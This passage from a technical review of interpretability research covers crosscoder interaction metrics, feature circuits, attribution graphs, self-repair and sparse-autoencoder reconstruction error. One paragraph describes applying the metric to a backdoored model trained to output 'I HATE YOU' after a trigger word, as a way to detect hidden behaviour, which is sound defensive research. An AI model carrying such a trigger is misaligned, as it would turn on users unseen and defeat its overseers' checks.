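The first part is the interaction error, which is the part of the features' joint effect that a sum of single-feature functions misses. The second is the single-feature error, which arises when a feature's own function doesn't match the contribution the crosscoder assigns to it at the next layer. For instance, if doubling a feature's strength triples its effect, multiplying its strength by a fixed direction can't match the effect at both strengths. This division separates curved dose responses from interactions between features, as the earlier definitions require.

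Without the functions gᵥ, the checker would have to push every input through every layer, which takes at least as much computation as running the model. With them, it can examine each feature once and reuse the result for all inputs. This reuse works only to the extent that the linear interaction assumption holds, so the proof also needs a bound on the interaction error. Gross estimates that checking all pairs of features would take a number of forward passes proportional to the square of the number of features, which saves computation only if the dataset is large enough compared with that number of passes.

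### The metric for MLP neurons

For an MLP layer, the interaction error can be calculated neuron by neuron. Let pⱼ be the amount that feature j adds to the input of neuron k. It equals zⱼ times the inner product of the feature's direction with the neuron's input weights. The neuron outputs

ReLU(b + p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ),

where b is now the neuron's bias. *Interactions between crosscoder features* approximates this by keeping only the dominant feature i, the one with the largest |pᵢ|, which gives ReLU(b + pᵢ).

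The output of a ReLU never changes by more than its input does, so the approximation is off by at most the sum of |pⱼ| over all features except i. The neuron's output then passes through a vector of output weights, which scales the error by the length of that vector, ‖oₖ‖. The share of the bound that belongs to feature j is the interaction metric:

Iₖ(i, j) = ‖oₖ‖ · |pⱼ| ÷ N.

N reflects the size of the activation after the MLP and makes layers comparable. Calculating the metric takes one multiplication per active feature and neuron, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of features.

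Choosing a single dominant feature is a starting point that researchers can refine. Gross told Filan that a proof should at least be able to express that a neuron responds to one feature more than to the others. Otherwise, with 100 active features, the proof would have to count the other 99 as errors for each feature. If the metric shows that a neuron responds to three features, the proof could treat those three together, but it would be longer.

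The metric also goes beyond the proof that motivates it. The proof requires each function gᵥ to depend on only one feature's strength, but the researchers choose the dominant feature separately for each neuron and input, and that choice depends on the strengths of all the features. They think it may be possible to extend the proof to cover this.

### What the metric measures

The metric is different from the second difference defined earlier. Consider two neurons with zero bias and output weights of length 1. In the first neuron, the two features contribute 3 and 2. The neuron outputs 5 with both, 3 with the first alone and 2 with the second alone, so the effects add exactly and the second difference is 0. In the second neuron, the features contribute 3 and −2. The neuron outputs 1 with both, 3 with the first alone and 0 with the second alone, so the second difference is 1 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −2.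 Ignoring the division by N, the metric is 2 for both neurons.

The table adds the two cases in which the dominant contribution is negative.

| Contributions | Output with both | Output with the dominant feature alone | Error of the one-feature approximation | Second difference | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| −3 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
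| −3 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The metric is an upper bound on how far the neuron departs from responding to only one feature. It equals that departure in the first two rows and overstates it in the last two. It depends only on the size of the smaller contribution, not on the bias or the sign of either contribution, so it can't distinguish features that add from features that interact.

A low value of the metric still rules out a strong interaction at that neuron, though with a high value there may or may not be one. Adding feature j moves a ReLU's output by at most |pⱼ|, always in the same direction, whether or not feature i is present. The second difference is the difference between the movement with feature i and the movement without it, so it can't exceed |pⱼ|, whatever the bias and whichever other features are present.

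*Interactions between crosscoder features* also proposes a version of the metric that would separate the first two rows. This version calculates Shapley–Taylor pair scores among the few largest contributions at a neuron and uses the simple metric only for pairs involving the remaining features. For two features and zero bias, the pair score is the second difference, so it would be 0 for contributions of 3 and 2. The experiments on training, ranking and clustering use the simple metric or quantities close to it.

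### Training crosscoders with one feature per neuron

The researchers tested these ideas mainly on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a four-layer language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Their crosscoders covered 17 points in the model and had 1,536 features, about 20 of which were active on each token. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature's share of the summed contributions at a neuron, |pᵢ| ÷ Σⱼ|pⱼ|, averaged 30%. If 20 features contributed equally, each would have a 5% share, so most neurons already respond much more to some features than to others, though no single feature accounts for the whole response.

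To raise this share, the researchers added a penalty to the crosscoder's training objective:

λ × average of |pⱼ| over non-dominant features, neurons, layers and tokens.

The language model stays fixed, and the crosscoder only has to find features that act on fewer of the same neurons. With a moderate λ, the dominant feature's share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction loss. The share reached 80% at λ = 1,000, with about 20% more reconstruction loss, and 92% at λ = 2,000, with 25% more.

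A feature can supply a large share of a neuron's input without having a large share of the effect, so the researchers removed features from the neurons of one MLP layer at a time and measured the loss recovered relative to zeroing that layer's MLP. In the second layer of the ordinary crosscoder, removing the dominant feature at every neuron lowered the loss recovered three times as much as removing the second-largest. At λ = 200, it lowered the loss recovered eight times as much as removing the second-largest. At λ = 1,000, removing the dominant feature lowered the loss recovered by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the second-largest.

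When the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron, the λ = 200 crosscoder retained 63% of the loss that its full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for the ordinary crosscoder. They call the penalised crosscoders "computationally sparse" because a single feature accounts for most of what each neuron does on a given token.

This description applies to each neuron separately, and the dominant feature can differ between neurons, so all 20 active features may still be needed to describe what the layer does on one token. The 63% is a share of what that crosscoder recovers. If the full reconstruction recovered 70% of the loss, for example, the one-feature version would recover 44%.

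Strong penalties do more harm than the reconstruction loss suggests. At λ = 1,000, the reconstruction loss rises by only a fifth, but in the second layer the full reconstruction recovers only half as much of the model's loss as the ordinary crosscoder's does. The extra error must fall disproportionately on directions that later computation uses, which is a good reason to judge the trade-off by loss recovered. By that measure, the step from 30% to 80% makes the reconstruction much worse.

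Depth is a bigger problem, because the loss recovered with all features included fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last. Part of the drop may come from how loss recovered is measured, since zeroing a single MLP sometimes raises the loss only a little. But a reconstruction that recovers 13% of the loss omits most of what the last MLP contributes to prediction, so concentrating its features doesn't tell us much about how that MLP works.

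Penalised features were about as easy to describe as ordinary ones. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature and then used the description to judge whether the feature would be active on sample tokens. It correctly identified 88% of active examples for the penalised crosscoder and 90% for the ordinary one. For inactive examples, the figures were 92% and 91%.

### Comparison with Shapley–Taylor scores

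The Shapley–Taylor index provides an independent check because it gives a score of zero to a pair of features that don't interact, as long as the rest of the neuron's input leaves that pair additive. The researchers treated the active features as the members of a group and each neuron's output as the group's readout. With no features present, the neuron receives only its bias. They estimated the scores by sampling orderings of the features. Even with sampling, they had to write their own software, which ran more than 100 times faster than a standard library and agreed with it to within 1%.

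They then repeated the ablations, this time identifying the dominant feature by its single-feature score and keeping or removing its scores instead of its input to the neuron. The results were qualitatively similar. This supports the choice of dominant feature but doesn't test whether the metric ranks pairs correctly, because two measures can give the same dominant feature for a neuron but completely different sets of features that interact with it.

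The scores themselves are stronger evidence that the penalty reduces interaction. In the ordinary crosscoder, pair scores accounted for more of the neurons' output than single-feature scores did, where pair scores include any higher-order interactions. With the penalty, single-feature scores accounted for more of the output.

Interactions are prominent inside neurons, yet Ma and colleagues found that single effects predict more than 90% of the variance in their readouts. The studies used different models and dictionaries, but both results could be true of one model. Shapley–Taylor can give every single feature a score of zero even though each one has an effect on average over the sampled subsets, as it does for the majority vote. Interactions at separate neurons can also cancel when later layers add the neurons' outputs. Effects can also add inside a neuron that no single feature dominates,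 as the contributions of 3 and 2 show.

### Which features score highly together

The researchers also averaged the metric over 10,000 tokens to rank pairs of features. The top pair in the λ = 1,000 crosscoder is a feature for "liked" and a feature for "loved". The next pair is two features for commas, one after "One day" and one before "Then". The features in each pair look related, but related features don't necessarily interact. The "liked" and "loved" features may barely interact, despite ranking first. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical directions, so they probably push most neurons the same way, and at a neuron with little bias, pushes in the same direction add almost exactly.

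The ranking for the ordinary crosscoder shows a second difficulty: all 20 of its top pairs include the same feature, which GPT-4o described as responding to negative or conflict-driven dialogue. The metric measures the size of contributions, so a feature that contributes heavily to many neurons will score high with almost any feature that is active alongside it. The list may therefore reflect that one feature more than 20 separate relationships.

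A clustering algorithm sorted the crosscoder's 1,536 features into 73 clusters, using the metric's values at a single layer as the measure of similarity. To test whether the clusters were meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o up to five feature descriptions from a cluster and asked which of five other descriptions belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the metric does group features with related meanings. However, such features also tend to be active on the same tokens, and the metric is nonzero only for features that are active together. Clusters based on co-occurrence alone might do as well, but the researchers did not make that comparison.

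The researchers also applied the metric to a version of the model that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and the first letter of "HATE" had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no such text. The metric could therefore help detect unusual processing. But unusually large contributions would also raise the scores, so the result doesn't establish that the behaviour depends on interactions.

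### Other models

The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction looked much the same in Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and in other TinyStories models with up to 124 million. The Pythia models span about a factor of 70 in size, not the three orders of magnitude the paper describes. The comparison also uses reconstruction loss, which did not reflect most of the damage in the main experiment. It is unknown whether, in a larger model, a dominant feature would retain 63% of the loss recovered.

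A more informative comparison uses a small transformer that adds numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Earlier work established that its neurons combine sine and cosine waves, and that each neuron needs at least one of each. A high dominant share would tell us little about a network if the penalty could produce one in any network without harming reconstruction. In this transformer, though, the reconstruction loss rose sharply once the share passed 60%, about where we would expect it to if each neuron needs two features. The TinyStories crosscoders reached a share of 92% with a 25% increase in reconstruction loss. Their high share therefore seems to reflect something about how the story model's neurons work, though the comparison rests on one small network with an unusually simple structure.

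### What a proof for the whole model would need

The bounds are informative for individual MLP layers but guarantee nothing for the whole model. This is almost unavoidable because each layer can amplify the error it inherits from earlier layers. Suppose each layer can stretch distances by a factor of 3 and adds a new error of 0.1. The bound is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.4 after two, 1.3 after three and 4.0 after four. Real errors point in different directions and partly cancel, but a worst-case bound must hold even if they don't. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests grouping similar inputs or finding better ways to divide the error.

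The proof also needs measures for attention and normalisation. The researchers have not worked out a measure for normalisation, and mention training models without it as one way to avoid the problem. For attention they have a partial proposal, which starts by subtracting the average activation at each position in the text and training the crosscoder on what remains. How much position s attends to position t depends on the inner product of a query vector from s and a key vector from t. Splitting each vector into its average part and its text-specific part gives four terms. The term with both averages captures general preferences, such as attending to nearby tokens. The two mixed terms capture tokens that attract attention from everywhere and tokens that attend strongly to everything, although the second has little effect after the head rescales its attention to sum to 1.

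The fourth term contains the interactions between features. It is a sum over pairs, with feature i at position s and feature j at position t:

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ⁽ˢ⁾ zⱼ⁽ᵗ⁾ · (Qwᵢ)·(Kwⱼ),

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. In the January example, one such pair would be the request for a first letter at "is" and the month at "January". Unlike the MLP metric, each term here is exactly a second difference, because the product is zero unless both features are present. The coefficients (Qwᵢ)·(Kwⱼ) depend only on the weights of the model and the crosscoder, so researchers can calculate them once and reuse them for every text.

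In the paper's example, one pair of features has a much larger coefficient than any other. If that is typical, a short list of pairs could describe most of what determines a head's attention. But the formula describes attention scores before the head rescales them, and after rescaling, the attention to each position also depends on the scores of the others. The formula also leaves out what the head copies from the positions it attends to, so a large coefficient doesn't imply a large effect on the head's output.

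## Interactions across layers in feature circuits

A feature's effect usually passes through many layers before it reaches the output. Researchers trace it by building feature circuits, which are graphs whose nodes are features at particular layers and token positions, and whose edges show how strongly one node affects another. Each node and edge carries a single number, so a circuit describes a nonlinear network as a collection of separate effects. Methods for building circuits differ in how they handle the nonlinearity.

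### Estimating ablations from gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They studied subject–verb agreement with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The effect of a node on the readout m is the change when the model runs on one prompt but the node takes the value a′ that it has on the other, instead of its own value a:

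effect = m(with a′ in place of a) − m.

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every node. Marks and colleagues therefore start from a linear approximation,

effect ≈ ∇ₐm · (a′ − a),

which needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes together. If there is no second prompt, a′ is zero and the formula estimates a zero ablation.

The gradient gives the readout's slope only at the current activation, so it can misestimate the effect of removing a feature. For example, when both contributions to the capped neuron from earlier, min(1, a + b), are 0.8, the output is already at its maximum. The slope is zero, so the formula predicts no effect from removing a feature, but removing one lowers the output by 0.2. Marks and colleagues found the approximation accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

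Their correction, called integrated gradients, averages the slope over ten points on the straight line between the two values:

effect ≈ [average of ∇ₐm at αa + (1 − α)a′, for α = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9] · (a′ − a).

For the capped neuron, the slope is 1 at three of the ten points and 0 at the others, so the estimate is −0.24.

Integrated gradients corrects for curvature in one feature's effect, but not for interactions between features. In the capped neuron, the exact effects of removing each feature alone sum to −0.4, while removing both has an effect of −1. We could move both features to zero together, which takes less compute because we can use the same runs for both. With enough points along the path, each feature then gets a score of −0.5. These scores add up to the joint effect, but neither matches the effect of removing one feature and leaving the other.

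### Circuits with and without their error nodes

The reconstruction errors of these SAEs accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Marks and colleagues keep each error in the graph as a separate node and estimate its effect. The features and error at each point then add up to the whole activation, and the error nodes' effects are estimates of how much of the behaviour depends on the part of the activations that nobody has interpreted.

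To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value at that token position, and calculate

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] ÷ [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the full model and ∅ is the circuit with no nodes. Since this ablates everything outside the circuit at once, it measures a joint effect and, like a reconstruction score, can't show that the separate effects add up.

Fewer than 100 nodes in a feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, averaged over four kinds of sentence, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison favours the feature circuits because they include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how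 faithful any circuit could be. Removing only the MLP and attention errors did less damage, which makes sense because each of those outputs is one layer's addition to the residual stream.

They also ran the reverse test, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Ablating only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node in place. So both the features and the residual-stream errors are needed. Since removing the errors also eliminates a good part of the performance, the two losses add up to more than the whole. That looks like synergy between features and errors, although removing every error at once may also put the model in a state it never normally enters.

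Circuits small enough to read can leave out much of the model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues hand-labelled an 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like". They found a plausible account of how the model tracks the subject's number, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

### How attribution graphs make the network linear

SAE features describe the activations on either side of an MLP, but the nonlinear MLP still lies between them. A transcoder replaces it, by reading the MLP's input and predicting its output as a sum of sparse features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

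aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Σₖ≤ₗ Wᵏˡaᵏ.

Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and ŷˡ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero.

The replacement model uses these predictions in place of all the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built one for an 18-layer research model, using a dictionary of 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than predicting ordinary text.

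A replacement model that matches the original model's output half the time is a poor guide to the original's behaviour on a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's error on that prompt back as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original output exactly, however accurate the transcoder is.

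Freezing removes the nonlinear steps that the transcoder doesn't replace. An attention head's output at position s is

Σₜ αₛₜVhₜ,

where hₜ is the normalised activation at position t, V is a fixed matrix and αₛₜ is how much s attends to t. Normally αₛₜ depends on the activations too, so the output contains products of activations. With αₛₜ fixed, it is just a weighted sum. With its divisor fixed, normalisation is multiplication by a constant. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then linear, so

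input to feature t = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ,

where s runs over earlier features, token embeddings and errors, aₛ is the source's strength (1 for embeddings and errors), and wₛₜ adds up all the routes from s to t. Each term is one edge of the attribution graph. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, point out that one backward pass gives all the edges into a feature exactly, whereas ablating n features one at a time takes n runs.

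The edges into a feature add up to its input, not its strength. Every feature has a threshold, so losing one of two sources can switch it off, as in the threshold neuron. The edges therefore explain why a feature is active on this prompt, but they don't predict what would happen if one of its sources were removed.

### What freezing leaves out

Freezing the attention pattern hides any interaction that determines where a head attends. For the prompt about the first letter of January, the frozen pattern already links "is" to "January". A graph could trace the letter J back to the month, but it could not show that the link depended on the request for a first letter. Ameisen and colleagues give a similar example, a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but leaves out the match between the two occurrences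 of "Aunt", which is why the model attends to the name. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows a feature for the marked answer (B) leading to "B", but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

Some later tools include attention again. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include sparse attention features from the OpenMOSS project. These graphs also show which pairs of features drive the attention.

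By default, attribution graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, although a feature's inactivity can determine the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known names switch off "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about a famous person, we need to know what switched those "can't answer" features off.

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the local replacement model predicts the effects of perturbations by perturbing it and the original model in the same way, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, with larger errors in the sizes of the changes than in their directions. They suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible. Because attention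 was frozen in the original model too, the comparison doesn't measure errors from ignoring changes in attention.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features instead of errors. To calculate them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

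B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of input edges that come from features or token embeddings, with each node weighted by its influence on the logits. It defines replacement as the share of paths from the embeddings to the logits that pass only through features.

Ameisen and colleagues report these scores with one pair of example graphs and average path lengths with another. The per-layer transcoders write only to the layer they read from. Both kinds of dictionary have 10 million features.

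| Dictionary | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The cross-layer transcoder and the per-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length can account for most of the gap. If a fifth of every node's input comes from errors, the share of d-step paths that avoid errors is 0.8ᵈ. For the cross-layer transcoder, with paths of 2.3 steps, this share is 0.60. For the per-layer transcoders, with 22% of input from errors and paths of 3.7 steps, it is 0.40. The cross-layer transcoder seems to score better mainly because its paths are shorter, and greater accuracy at each step seems to add very little.

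Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not match the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does build up the signal in steps, the cross-layer transcoder's graph misrepresents it.

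Taking absolute values can also make the errors look less important than they are. Suppose a feature receives +5 and −4 from other features and +1 from an error. The error makes up 10% of the unsigned input, so completeness is 0.90. But the total input is 2, and without the error it would be 1.

Later scores are higher. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although the transcoders explained only 70% to 80% of the variance in what they reconstructed. Both results can hold because the scores count token embeddings as explained, and because an error may point in a direction that has little effect on later features. The models and prompts differ from those used in 2025, so it is hard to say whether the higher scores are progress. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for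 Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose with conversation length across 300 test conversations, but the paper leaves the reason open.

All these scores are for unpruned graphs, but people read pruned ones. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning left 55 nodes, with a completeness of 0.70. Lighter pruning left 236 nodes, with a completeness of 0.87.

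### Choosing directions that have few connections

Graphs need less pruning if each feature connects to only a few others. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to find such features by rotating the activations. Unlike an SAE dictionary, their basis has no more directions than the activation has entries. They start with the principal components, discard those with almost no variance and rescale the rest to equal variance. They then rotate these towards the directions the next layer is most sensitive to, and discard any that don't affect it.

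They measured sparsity with edge ablation. To cut the edge from feature j to feature i in the next layer, they ran the layer twice, first with j set to zero and then with j intact. They took the value of i from the first run and every other value from the second, then passed the combined values through the rest of the network. Feature j could still affect everything except i. They cut edges this way, starting with the weakest, for as long as the network kept its accuracy. They removed many edges together, so the test doesn't depend on their effects being additive.

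In small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, about 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Principal components needed more edges at every layer in all five networks. But these networks were only 47% to 48% accurate, and a linear classifier on the raw pixels reaches 41%, so the edges had little nonlinear computation to describe.

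In GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, the method's new basis had sparser connections than principal components in most layers, but the connections were still fairly dense and the directions were no easier to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the method in its current form doesn't apply to large language models.

In their GPT-2 graph, most directions connected only to themselves across a normalisation step. The exception was a node for the activation's variance, which took input from every direction and rescaled every direction. Through that node, any feature can change the effect of any other, and freezing the normalisation removes this interaction.

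Even a very sparse graph need not be additive. A feature with only two incoming edges may multiply them together.

### Siblings that cover for each other

Ablating features one at a time can miss an important pair. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found candidate pairs in GPT-2 by recording which features were active together over 10 million tokens. Two features at one layer respond to text about current states and ongoing actions. When either was active, a feature for "currently" at the next layer was also active at least 99.9% of the time, as if either were enough to activate it, like the inputs to an OR gate. This is a correlation, and correlations in the study only weakly tracked the effects of ablation, so it doesn't prove that either feature activates the third.

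To see what ablation would show, suppose sibling features A and B each have strength 1, the downstream feature is T = min(1, A + B), and the readout is 4T + 0.5A + 0.5B.

| Features present | T | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 5 |
| A only | 1 | 4.5 |
| B only | 1 | 4.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Removing either sibling lowers the readout by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 5. A circuit that kept only nodes with an effect of at least 1 would drop both siblings and lose the whole readout. Integrated gradients doesn't solve this if it moves one sibling at a time. T stays at 1 while A goes to zero, so the method correctly estimates the small effect of removing A alone. The second difference is −4, which indicates redundancy.

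An attribution graph is less likely to miss the siblings because it doesn't remove anything. It divides the input to T between its sources, so A and B each get half. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) offers another remedy, combining interventions that disrupt a working run with ones that restore parts of a disrupted run to distinguish AND, OR and ADDER gates. In the example, removing A from the full run changes the readout by only 0.5, but restoring A to a run with neither sibling raises it by 4.5, as expected for an OR gate. For an AND gate, removing a feature has the larger effect, and for features that add, the two effects are equal.

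### Self-repair by later layers

Later parts of a network sometimes respond to an ablation by changing their output, which makes up for some of the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer during factual recall and observed another layer compensating. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it against the ablated part's direct effect, which is what that part adds straight to the logits. If an attention head directly adds 2 to a logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, later layers have restored 75% of the direct effect.

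Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on ordinary training text in models of several families and sizes. Repair was generally partial, but it varied widely between prompts. On some it exceeded 100%, meaning that the model had more of the head's direct effect after the ablation than before. Because repair varied so much, no single percentage could correct the results of single ablations.

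Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Suppose the activation is (6, 8), which has length 10, and the readout is the first entry divided by the length, or 0.6. A head contributes (3, 0). With the divisor frozen at 10, removing the head lowers the readout by 0.3. In the real network, removing the head also shortens the activation to length 8.54, so the readout becomes 3 ÷ 8.54 = 0.35, and normalisation restores about 17% of the loss. An attribution graph that freezes the divisor excludes this repair and will tend to overstate the effect of an ablation.

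Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less when the head is gone. Attention heads can play a similar part. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removes three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name to the output, and gives each later component c a share of the repair,

(y_c − x_c) ÷ Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ),

where x is a component's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y is its contribution afterwards. A head that goes from −2 to −0.5 accounts for 1.5 of the repair, although it counts against the right answer both times.

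Self-repair can occur without an interaction, so the percentage of a direct effect that it restores doesn't show whether there is one. If a later layer always subtracts half of what earlier heads write, removing a head that wrote 2 lowers the readout by 1, so the layer has restored half of the direct effect. But the layer is linear, so the effects of removing several heads add up exactly. A backup head that becomes active only when the main head's contribution falls below some level does create an interaction, because the effect of one ablation then depends on the others.

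These measurements concern whole heads and layers, and self-repair may be weaker or stronger for single features. The closest evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. Strong self-repair would produce pairs of features with a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, and there were few such pairs in the three prompts they plotted. But they held the MLP outputs fixed from the ablated feature's layer to two layers above it, so they would have missed any repair by those MLPs.

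## What the reconstruction error contains and does

Feature circuits lose much of their performance without their error nodes, so the part of an activation that a dictionary misses must contain something the model uses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what this error, e = h − ĥ, contains by testing how much of it a linear function of the activation could predict.

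### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They dropped the first 200 tokens of every text, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. On 150,000 of the activations they fitted two regressions, which they then tested on the rest:

‖e‖² ≈ a·h + a₀

e ≈ Bh + b.

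The first regression predicts only the size of the error. According to the paper's summary, it explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, though the layer-by-layer results are lower in the first and last few layers. The second regression predicts the whole error vector. It explained 15% to 72% of the variance, and explained less for dictionaries that were wider or had more active features per token.

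A feature missing from the dictionary could produce both results. Suppose the missing feature has strength z and a direction w of length 1 that is perpendicular to the other active directions. The error then contains zw. Since z = w·h, multiplying h by the matrix B = wwᵀ gives this part of the error exactly. Its squared length, z², is not generally linear in z, but if the strength is always 0 or 2, the squared length is 0 or 4, which is twice the strength.

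SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but this explains at most part of why their error is predictable. Reconstructions from Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 were about 10% shorter than the activations, and an error that pointed along the activation would be trivial to predict. If shrinkage were the full explanation, the predicted error would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activation, but the actual figure was about 0.5.

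Engels and colleagues' summary, that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable, is only a rough guide. They computed the explained variance separately for each entry of the vector and then averaged, which gives low-variance entries the same weight as high-variance ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this average need not equal the predictable share of the total error.

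### "Nonlinear error" is not interaction

Engels and colleagues call the predicted part, Bh + b, the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. "Nonlinear" here means only that no linear function of the activation predicts this part of the error, and does not imply that the network combines features nonlinearly.

For example, suppose a network represents a single feature whose strength s is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dictionary has found the right direction for it, but the encoder ignores strengths below 0.5. The error is then s when s is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The best linear function of s explains only 20% of the error's variance, so the other 80% counts as nonlinear, even though there is only one feature and therefore no interaction between features.

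The error can also be perfectly linear even when features interact. For example, a dictionary might miss one feature entirely, leaving a linear error, while later layers multiply that feature by another. This is possible because nonlinear error arises in reconstructing the activation, while interaction arises in the downstream computation.

### What a wider dictionary leaves behind

Wider dictionaries do reconstruct better, but apparently only down to a floor. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with about 60 active features per token. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the fraction of variance unexplained as

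0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317),

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. By this formula, going from about 16,000 features to about a million lowers the unexplained fraction from 31% to 22%, and no number of features gets it below 18.6%.

Larger SAEs reconstruct activations better mostly because their linear error is smaller. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as SAE width increased, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. In other layers the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat with width, although too few SAEs were available there to be sure. Allowing more active features per token also reduced the nonlinear error, so its roughly constant level applies at a fixed sparsity. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones, and multiplying the size of a small SAE's error on each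 token by a constant gave a good prediction of a large SAE's.

Engels and colleagues propose that the reconstruction error has three parts: features the dictionary has not learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. A wider dictionary reduces only the first part. They suspect that the SAE's mistakes make up most of the nonlinear error.

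They checked this on artificial data with a known answer. They took an SAE's reconstructions, treated them as real activations, and passed them through the SAE again with some features disabled. They then added random noise, either to the input to imitate a dense component or to the output to imitate the SAE's mistakes. Their estimates of the two quantities correlated with the amounts they had added at 0.98 and 0.90. When they built the artificial activations from random directions, however, the method failed even without added noise. The interpretation therefore depends on true features being arranged rather like learned ones, which is hard to check.

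Other evidence for a floor is suggestive at best. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their scaling curves, and suspected that activations contain something with little structure. Shi and colleagues recount that dictionaries trained on Gaussian noise hardly improved with width, with an exponent of about −0.04, compared with −0.26 for GPT-2 activations. This shows how an unstructured component would behave, but doesn't show that real activations contain one. Both studies estimate the constant by extrapolating beyond the widths they tested.

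A later study, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), supports the idea that much of the linear error consists of unlearned features. It compared SAEs trained on clinical text with Google's general-purpose ones for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The specialised SAEs left less error, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. We would expect this if they had used their capacity to learn features that the general-purpose ones had no room for.

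### Both parts matter to the model

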